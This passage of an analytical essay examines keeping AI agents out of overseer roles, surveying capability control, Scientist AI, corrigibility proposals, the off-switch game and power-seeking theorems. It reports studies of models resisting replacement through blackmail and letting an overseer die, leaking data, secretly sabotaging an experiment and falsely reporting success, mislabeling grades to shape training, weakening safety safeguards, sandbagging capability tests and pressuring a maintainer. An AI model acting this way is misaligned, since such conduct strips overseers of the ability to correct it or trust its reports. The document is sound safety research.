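The philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). His methods of "capability control" included boxing, which confines an AI and limits its contact with the world, and tripwires, which shut it down if tests find signs of danger. He also discussed stunting, which limits an AI's hardware, memory or information and is the closest of these to capability restriction. The dilemma with stunting is that a lightly stunted AI might be clever enough to overcome its limits, while a heavily stunted one is just ordinary software. Bostrom regarded capability control as a temporary measure at best. Carlsmith quotes his prediction about a confined superintelligence: "sooner or later, it will out."

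In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building "tool AI", which would give people information and leave them to act on it. Google Maps, for example, finds a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. Bostrom objected that a program that searches widely enough for solutions might find a plan that its user wouldn't recognize as harmful. Tools also tend to turn into agents, such as self-driving taxis that both find the route and drive it, because people get tired of carrying out instructions that the software could carry out itself.

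Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different division of labor in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagined many separate AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design a circuit board and another test the design. Together the services could do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services, but none would need goals beyond its task. Drexler also thought designers could prevent collusion by giving the services different training, information and roles.

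A circuit-design service would make a poor overseer because it would know little about anything except circuits. However, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that the leading AI companies have mostly chosen to build general agents that can do almost any task.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose "Scientist AI", a system that would be highly intelligent without being an agent. They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals, and argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they fear. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

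The system has one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Suppose somebody asks whether a new drug will damage the liver. A theory with a 70% chance of being right implies a 2% risk, and a rival theory with a 30% chance implies a 40% risk. The system weighs both and answers 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or 13.4%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would answer 2%, which is dangerously overconfident.

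A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. It would estimate the chance of harm before each of the agent's actions, and the software would block any action whose estimate exceeded a threshold. This would give the Scientist AI one of the overseer's powers, a veto, and it would be good at judging other agents. It would stay out of the rest of the overseer's role mainly because it would have no goals of its own. In Carlsmith's terms, the proposal depends on controlling the AI's motives at least as much as its options.

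### The case for a harmless predictor

It is hard to be sure that a very intelligent system has no goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that their training method would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

Ordinary language models learn to imitate text, so they may pick up the goals of the people who wrote it. The proposed method would instead turn a sentence such as "the bridge is safe" into a record that a particular engineer said so on a particular date. The trained system, called the Predictor, would then work out from all the evidence whether the bridge is actually safe, allowing for the possibility that the engineer was lying.

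The proposed method also rules out rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its predictions. Suppose it predicts that a bank will fail, customers hear about it and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Rewarding this success would teach the Predictor to cause the events it predicts. Instead, the Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and no reward depends on what happens after it answers.

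The central result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Training scores each possible Predictor by how far its answers are from the best estimates the data allow. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar scores, before training has favored any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and the result is useful only if the real ones are small.

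Bengio and his co-authors argue that R is small because a serious catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate harm many times in a coordinated way, and few possible Predictors would do that. They also argue that C is small because training never rewards dangerous behavior. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured R or C for a working system. The paper also lists what the data-processing step must achieve but does not supply a finished program for it.

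Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models.

### Abilities an overseer needs

A developer who still wants to use agents could withhold only the abilities an overseer needs. An overseer has to plan far ahead, evaluate other agents, allocate resources and persuade people. Some agents could do their jobs without one or more of these abilities.

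Persuasion is probably the easiest ability to do without. An agent that repairs software doesn't need to win an argument with its manager, so the company could limit it to submitting code and filling in a standard report. This would limit how the agent communicates, but it would probably still know how to persuade, because it was trained on a vast amount of human writing. But a sales agent, or a personal assistant that argues with a store about a refund, can't do its job without persuasion.

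Many jobs also need little long-range planning. A translation program can finish one document before it considers the next. The 2025 Scientist AI paper mentions short planning horizons as a way to stop an agent from developing complicated and dangerous plans. But for this limit to be effective, a company would also have to restrict the notes an agent can pass from one session to the next.

Allocating resources requires both skill and authority. The skill is hard to remove from a capable agent, because dividing a budget among projects takes much the same skill as dividing time among tasks. The company can more easily withhold authority by restricting the agent's permissions. It can also withhold information, since an agent that doesn't know what other departments need can't set a sensible budget for them.

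The ability to evaluate other agents is the hardest to withhold. A good programming agent has to find mistakes in its own code, and the same skill lets it find mistakes in another agent's code. An agent that recognizes good work in its own field therefore already has much of what it needs to supervise other agents in that field. If the developer removed the skill, the agent would make more mistakes and people would have to check more of its work.

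The developer must also check that a withheld ability is really missing before relying on its absence. Carlsmith warns that an AI might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, and that a poorly designed test might miss an ability even if the AI tries its best. He thinks existing methods for removing particular knowledge from a trained model could be useful. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

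### Agents in senior work

A restriction that suits an agent's first job may not last. Suppose a company starts with an agent that fills in order forms. The agent does well, so the company lets it negotiate with suppliers, which requires persuasion. Next it manages three-year contracts, which require planning, and then it checks the orders of five newer agents. Each step saves money, and none looks like a decision to create a rival to the purchasing manager, but by the end the agent can do most of her job. Promotion similarly brings generals closer to the ruler's powers. An agent's abilities can also grow without any promotion if the company replaces its model with a better one.

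AI companies are already giving agents more demanding research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
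|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The company is getting more unaided work out of its agents, and their success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled. The agents themselves may have improved less than the table suggests, because researchers may also have learned which tasks to give them.

Some of this work, such as monitoring training runs for problems, resembles supervision. Agents succeeded at that monitoring 79% of the time, compared with 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Noticing that a training run has gone wrong is a step toward judging whether a model is trustworthy, though it is much easier.

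People may also need agents to supervise other agents, because there is so much work to check. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher each day (5.7 eight-hour workdays). A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day reviewing that activity would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it.

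Anthropic already relies on automated monitors for most of this checking. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that one system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people. Software therefore chooses which flagged transcripts people see, about one in 2,000. This may be the only practical way to check so much activity, but it gives whoever controls the ranking considerable influence over what the human overseers know.

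Writing evaluation code gives an agent a different kind of influence. An agent that writes a test for deception has to know what deception looks like and how the test detects it, so its developer can't easily withhold that knowledge. The agent may also be able to weaken the test. OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes. An agent could do this without seeking power, for example because a safeguard kept interrupting its task.

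Agents also help develop their successors. OpenAI researchers told interviewers that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the early training of GPT-6.2 Astra. For the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas they discussed. At Anthropic, Claude led an estimated 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, where "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relied partly on Claude's own ratings of how much it had done.

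A developer that wants to withhold an ability has to withhold it again from each new model. If the current model chooses its successor's training examples, it could give the successor an ability that the current model lacks. It might do so by accident, since examples that teach a model to manage a long software project also teach it to plan.

### Narrow systems, alone and in combination

The best reply is that a lot of valuable work doesn't need a general agent. Bengio and his co-authors give medical and scientific systems and self-driving cars as examples of narrow AI, and suggest that narrow agents might be safe if their abilities are limited enough. A system that reads X-rays can save lives without knowing how to run a hospital. OpenAI's figures also show that an agent can be good at one research task and poor at another, so abilities don't all have to develop together. This makes trying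 to limit an agent's abilities look more reasonable, though it doesn't prove that a developer can choose which ones to leave out.

Narrow systems could help with oversight. Carlsmith hopes for AI systems that are too weak to overpower humanity but strong enough to make people much better at handling AI. For example, a program that finds security flaws might protect a company's permission system without being able to manage the company.

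However, people can combine narrow systems. Suppose one system makes long-term plans, another evaluates agents, a third divides up budgets and a fourth writes persuasive messages. None of them could replace a manager alone. But a short program could get a plan from the first, use the second to critique it, get a budget from the third and use the fourth to explain the result to the staff. The combination might be able to do the manager's job even though tests had shown that each system lacked some of the abilities the job requires. As with the table of permissions, a safety check has to cover everything the systems can do together.

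In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors recognized this danger in their own proposal. A user could turn a Scientist AI into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having another program carry out the answers. They also warned that narrow agents might collude. Their 2026 safety argument covers a single Predictor and leaves open what happens when several interact or when somebody builds an agent around one. Drexler's separate services would be safer if people controlled the connections between them, but a company in a hurry has an obvious reason to automate those connections too.

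Competition makes this more likely. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. A lab that used restricted agents would lose less than this, because they would still be useful, but it might fall behind.

The Rundown AI reports that METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. A rival improving at the old rate would need almost two years to match one year of that progress. The estimate is uncertain, partly because METR had no controlled experiment. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

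A single company therefore has little reason to accept the loss unless its competitors do too. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, but regulators would still need a way to measure the abilities it restricted.

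LawZero's guardrail partly avoids this problem because companies could add it to their existing agents instead of giving them up. But Bengio and his co-authors say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so LawZero would have to keep pace with the companies whose models it wants to check. In the short term, it plans to adapt an existing frontier model, which would help it keep up. In the 2025 paper, though, Bengio and his co-authors expect weaker safety assurances from such a model than from a Scientist AI trained from scratch, because the adapted model would already have learned to imitate people.

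## Does the bar make an AI agent corrigible?

Permissions, laws and missing abilities can all keep an AI agent out of its overseer's role. The bar is meant to make the agent accept correction, but an agent may resist correction for reasons unrelated to the role.

### Four requirements

The usual definition of corrigibility comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They ask at least four things of an agent:

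1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves people's ability to correct it, and any agent it builds is corrigible too.

Barring an AI agent from its overseer's role helps get the agent to accept shutdown if it wanted that role, but not if it resists shutdown to finish its task.

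A permissions bar may stop the agent from reaching its off switch at all, but Soares and colleagues warn against relying on this. They think it is unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a very intelligent agent might get around limits that looked solid. They compare it to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil.

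A bar can make manipulation more likely. It may leave indirect control as the agent's best alternative to loyalty, and an AI agent often gains indirect control by manipulating a person. Penalizing manipulation may not solve the problem. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalized for deceiving its programmers still has a reason to look for unpenalized ways to influence their beliefs.

A bar gives an agent no particular reason to repair safety measures, as the earlier example of the disabled shutdown tool showed. Strict permissions may even hinder repairs, because the agent needs some access to the shutdown system to fix it. The overseer can withhold that access and ask the agent to report faults instead.

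A bar on one agent also doesn't automatically cover the agents it builds. The eunuch Cao Teng could not become emperor, but his adoptive great-grandson did. An overseer can extend the bar to everything the agent creates, as in permission systems where a new account never has more rights than its creator. This keeps the new agents out of the overseer's role but doesn't make them accept shutdown.

### Compensating an agent for shutdown

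Designers could instead try to remove the agent's reason for avoiding shutdown. Soares and colleagues examine utility indifference, a technique that one of them, Stuart Armstrong, had proposed. Suppose an agent expects 50 points if it keeps working and none if somebody presses its off switch. If the designers award it 50 points for being shut down, it values both outcomes equally and has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the switch.

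The award has to be exactly right. At 40 points the agent would still make some effort to protect itself. At 60 it would try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. A bar lowers H, the value of holding the role, while compensation is meant to reduce F, the value of freedom from correction, to zero.

The award also has to change with the agent's prospects, which causes a problem when the agent builds something. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines and can save one point of effort by leaving out the code that makes them obey the off switch. Leaving out the code raises the score it expects from continuing to work to 51 points, so the award for shutdown rises to 51 as well. The agent leaves out the code because it gains a point whether or not it is shut down.

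Compensation can even give the agent a reason to press its own off switch. In the paper's example, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses the off switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the compensation formula would give the agent 10 points for being shut down, and it would get 10 points however the coin landed. Soares and colleagues concluded that no known design met all their requirements.

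### The off-switch game

Another proposal is to make the agent unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure whether the action is good.

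Suppose the action is worth 40 to the human if it is good and −50 if it is bad, and the robot thinks it has a 60% chance of being good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4. If the robot waits, a human with perfect judgment will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. The robot leaves the off switch alone because the human's decision gives it useful information.

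| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acts at once | Waits for a human who is always right | Waits for a human who is wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 24 | 10.8 |
| 95% | 35.5 | 38 | 25.9 |

The robot has less reason to wait if it is confident and the human is unreliable. In the last row of the table, it would wait for a perfect human but bypass one who is often wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. Their model of human error is milder than the table's, because their human errs mostly when little is at stake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) changes the game so that the human sends the robot signals about what people prefer. It repeats the warning that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too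 certain what people want and knows they are irrational.

The overconfident robot bypasses the switch because it expects the human to make a mistake, not because it wants the human's job. Barring it from that job would therefore leave its motive in place. A very able agent might also be right that its overseer makes many mistakes, which would give it more reason to act alone.

Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that uncertainty doesn't help if the designers have misdescribed what the agent should find out. An agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

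### Why most goals favor staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many simplified environments, most possible goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. A goal here is a score for each state the agent might reach. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

Suppose that shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign the scores 1 to 4 to these four states, and shutdown gets the top score in 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that cares only about where it ends up does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. Moving into a ghost ends the game, while other moves leave thousands of outcomes open. Most ways of scoring the outcomes therefore favor staying alive, even though few of these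 scoring systems resemble the game's real points.

Turner and colleagues don't discuss bars, but the example suggests that a bar might achieve little. Suppose that in one of the three states the agent holds the overseer's role, and a bar removes that state. Staying on is then best under two-thirds of the possible scorings instead of three-quarters. If the agent had thousands of other outcomes to choose from, removing one would hardly matter.

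The theorems describe agents that, unlike real AI systems, always make the best possible choice in a finite world. They also count every possible goal equally, although developers don't choose goals at random. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar extended the argument in 2023 to goals that an agent learns in training. But Turner has since argued that trained systems do not, in general, optimize the reward they were trained on. Whether today's leading models treat shutdown as something to avoid is an open question.

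The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that power would be useful for many goals but argues that agents won't necessarily pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible reasons.

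Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity, and resisting shutdown is a much smaller step. A model's answer to a question is also weak evidence of what it would do if it had a task, an email account and a few hours before being replaced.

### Models that faced replacement

*Agentic misalignment*, published by the AI company Anthropic, describes 2025 experiments that put 16 models from several developers in roughly that position. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handled email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. Alex learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to replace it with another model that day, and that he was having an affair. The emails also implied that honest persuasion had failed and that nobody else could intervene in time. Nobody told the models to blackmail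 Johnson, but blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement.

The researchers varied two things, the threat of replacement and a conflict over goals. In one version, they told the model to serve American interests, and the company planned to replace it with a model that had the opposite aim. In another, they gave the model no particular goal and described its replacement as a better-performing system with the same priorities. In a third, they guaranteed that the model would stay in place, but the company turned away from the model's goal. The model could then leak military blueprints to a rival firm that shared the goal, though this would not give it more influence at its own company. Each figure below comes from 100 runs.

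| Model | Blackmail: replacement has opposite goals | Blackmail: replacement has same goals | Leaks: goal conflict, no replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

When the models faced neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict, the only misbehavior was a single leak by one model. GPT-4.1 resisted a replacement that would work against its goal but accepted one that shared its priorities. For Claude Opus 4, however, the threat of replacement alone was nearly enough to cause misbehavior, although its motive is unclear. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted that the new system had the same priorities.

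None of these agents could have taken Johnson's role as overseer, but many still resisted by trying to control his decision. In a more contrived version, Johnson was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the agent could cancel the call for help. Claude Opus 4 canceled it in 65% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 94%. In those runs, the agent removed its overseer even though his role was worth nothing to it.

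These rates are weak evidence of how often agents would do such things at work. Anthropic had adjusted the scenarios until Claude models misbehaved, and knew of no similar cases in real use at the time. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Johnson in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. The agent also had no chance of taking over Johnson's role in any version of the experiments. They therefore show that agents may resist without any prospect of the role, but not how much more an agent would resist with one.

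### What newer models do

Anthropic's researchers found that telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Later training reduced the rate much further. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward stopped blackmailing people in tests, and that explaining principles alongside examples of good behavior worked better than examples alone. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 study of 22 models from nine developers, also found that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have greatly reduced the problem in their latest models. A commenter on the study cautions that these models are very good at recognizing tests.

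Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other failures in newer models. In one simulation, a model worked as a research agent at an AI company and objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project leader overruled it and restricted where it could post. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11. In one run, it secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only under direct questioning. Ten of the twelve models tested never interfered secretly, but many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, interfered in 13 of 20 runs and told the team.

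In another experiment, Claude models had to judge whether a different Claude model had followed its instructions. The model being judged had refused, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. With the consequences reversed, it was wrong 3% of the time. With stricter instructions, it gave the correct label 92% of the time. Lynch and colleagues had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, such as refusals to help with mass surveillance, so models from other companies might fail in the same way over other issues.

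The models in these experiments objected to a task or protected a behavior, and none of them stood to gain a position. But a model that changes a grade to influence training takes over part of its overseer's job, because it helps decide what the next model will be like. A bar on approving payments or changing permissions would not prevent this.

Lynch and colleagues describe a similar case that happened outside a simulation. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

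### Training agents to accept correction

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal. The agent would aim to help a particular person understand, guide, correct and control it, and would value everything else only as a means to that. It would protect itself to remain useful, but would stop as soon as the person told it to shut down. This goal would give the agent a reason to repair a broken off switch, whereas barring it from its overseer's role would not.

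In one of the paper's examples, an agent finds a refrigerator open and doesn't know whether the owner left it that way on purpose. The agent closes the door because the owner can easily warm the food up later but can't save spoiled food, and then it tells the owner what it did. The paper also suggests that corrigibility might reinforce itself, because a nearly corrigible agent would help its overseer find and fix its remaining faults. This is plausible, but the paper is a research plan and reports no experiments.

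Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the ordinary task as a goal but ranks four others above it:

1. Defer to the human.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible changes.
5. Do the task.

Each goal is weighted heavily enough that the lower ones can't outweigh it. For example, if acting without permission loses an agent 100 points and the task can never earn it more than 10, no success at the task could make up for the loss. Nayebi proves that an agent with a single ordinary reward can't meet all of Soares and colleagues' shutdown criteria in every environment. He also proves that his ranked goals make an agent defer in a version of the off-switch game, and extends the result to agents that build other agents.

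The proofs assume that the agent has learned the five goals fairly accurately, and a developer would still have to ensure this in unfamiliar situations. The proofs also don't help once a hacker has modified the agent. Nayebi shows that no general method can decide whether such an agent will ever stop being corrigible, which is much like the result Harrison and colleagues reached about access rights. A developer can still check the agent's behavior over a limited number of steps.

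If either approach worked, the agent wouldn't want to replace its overseer, so a bar would only be a backup, though one worth having until someone can show that the training has worked.

### Obeying a bad overseer

An agent that always accepts correction will also accept it from a cruel or foolish overseer. Potham and Harms describe an agent that refuses its overseer's order for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. They count this refusal as a failure of corrigibility, because the agent is pursuing something other than its overseer's power to direct it.

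In response, they call for certifying and auditing human overseers and making them legally responsible for what their agents do. They also want technical limits on some harmful actions, regardless of who orders them. Someone has to choose these limits, which are exceptions to pure corrigibility.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so an agent can accept every correction and still do harm, or resist correction and still do good. His design benefits people on average only if the overseer switches the agent off whenever that would be better. He calls this assumption mild, but an overseer with two minutes for each request might not meet it.

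Lynch and colleagues tested something like this with a fictional founder who was closing his company and wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs. In one run it instead warned investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. The researchers point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules call for the AI to refuse to help but take no action against the user.

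A bar fits well with this third course. It keeps an agent from replacing a bad overseer, but it doesn't require the agent to carry out his orders. The agent can decline to help him and still let him switch it off.

### Agents far abler than their overseers

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* considers lack of ability, architecture and values as safeguards for a superintelligent agent. Assuming the agent is superintelligent rules out a lack of ability, and nobody has yet demonstrated an architecture that such an agent could not get around. That leaves the agent's values as the most likely safeguard, and barring the agent from its overseer's role doesn't give it the values it would need.

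The paper compares this problem with the Roman dictatorship. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months, but he was supposed to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days, and resigned. In the paper's account, the arrangement worked because a dictator was only somewhat more capable than other Romans, belonged to a community that expected him to give up power, and would suffer consequences if he didn't. All three conditions would be weaker for a superintelligent agent.

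If the superintelligent agent did better than human institutions in one area after another, legislators might also gradually hand it the overseer's role, like the company that kept promoting its purchasing agent. Each decision could be lawful and democratic, and the bar would fail even though the agent had done nothing to break it.

### What agency economics can tell us

Much of the evidence about bars comes from viziers, eunuchs and army officers, and it may not apply to AI. On a related question, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that economic research on agents gives little support to the fear that they become more dangerous as they become more capable. He imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that more capable agents would leave the child worse off.

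Armstrong replied that history is full of monarchs whose own agents deposed them. A rich child today is safe largely because courts enforce contracts and punish theft, but they might not be able to restrain advanced AI. The old English rule on guardians supports both sides, since the child could benefit from an able guardian but needed a court to control the guardian.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the research and found that it didn't settle the argument. Few economic models include an agent much more capable than the person it works for, and small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its results. Most models also assume that contracts are enforceable and that agents work for pay, and neither assumption clearly fits AI.

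Their assessment seems right, though it applies more to some of the models in the earlier sections than to others. Gehlbach's model lets the deputy overthrow the ruler, so it drops the assumption about contracts and is closer to the AI case than a model of an ordinary firm is. But its deputy still wants the ruler's income, which an AI agent may not want.

### How AI agents differ from viziers and generals

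A developer can run thousands of copies of one model. Human plotters have to guess whether others will join them, as Singh's unit commanders did, but a copy might predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. If an attempt fails, the model loses little when the developer shuts down one copy and leaves the rest running, but retraining could change every copy at once.

Copies also help the overseer by making a test repeatable. Anthropic's researchers put each model through the same crisis a hundred times to see how often it was loyal, which no emperor could have done with a eunuch. Such tests are much less useful if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

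Rulers could isolate a servant or bar him from the throne, but they had little control over what he wanted. Even years of training did not keep the Mamluks loyal to a new sultan. Developers can change a model's motives much more directly, and newer Claude models blackmail less often, which suggests that this can work. But training can also produce motives that nobody intended, as with the Claude models that changed grades to protect behavior they approved of.

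AI agents have no bodies to protect and, unlike eunuchs and Mamluk officers, no families to provide for. An AI agent has no obvious use for an income or a dynasty, so the overseer's role may be worth much less to it than a throne was to a general. If so, a bar does little to reduce the agent's incentive to take the role. The same difference weakens several safeguards that work on humans, because a developer can't keep an agent loyal with a pension or a promise to look after its children.

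Bars on people, such as the one that kept Tang eunuchs off the throne, have also depended on shared ideas about who may rule. AI agents share no such convention. If a purchasing agent starts approving orders that should go to its manager, the shipping agent will refuse them only if somebody has built it to check who approved them. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow, but nothing ensures that one company's agent will help enforce another company's rules.

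People would probably object if an agent openly claimed a manager's title, but they might not notice if it sent orders from her account, because the orders would appear to come from her.
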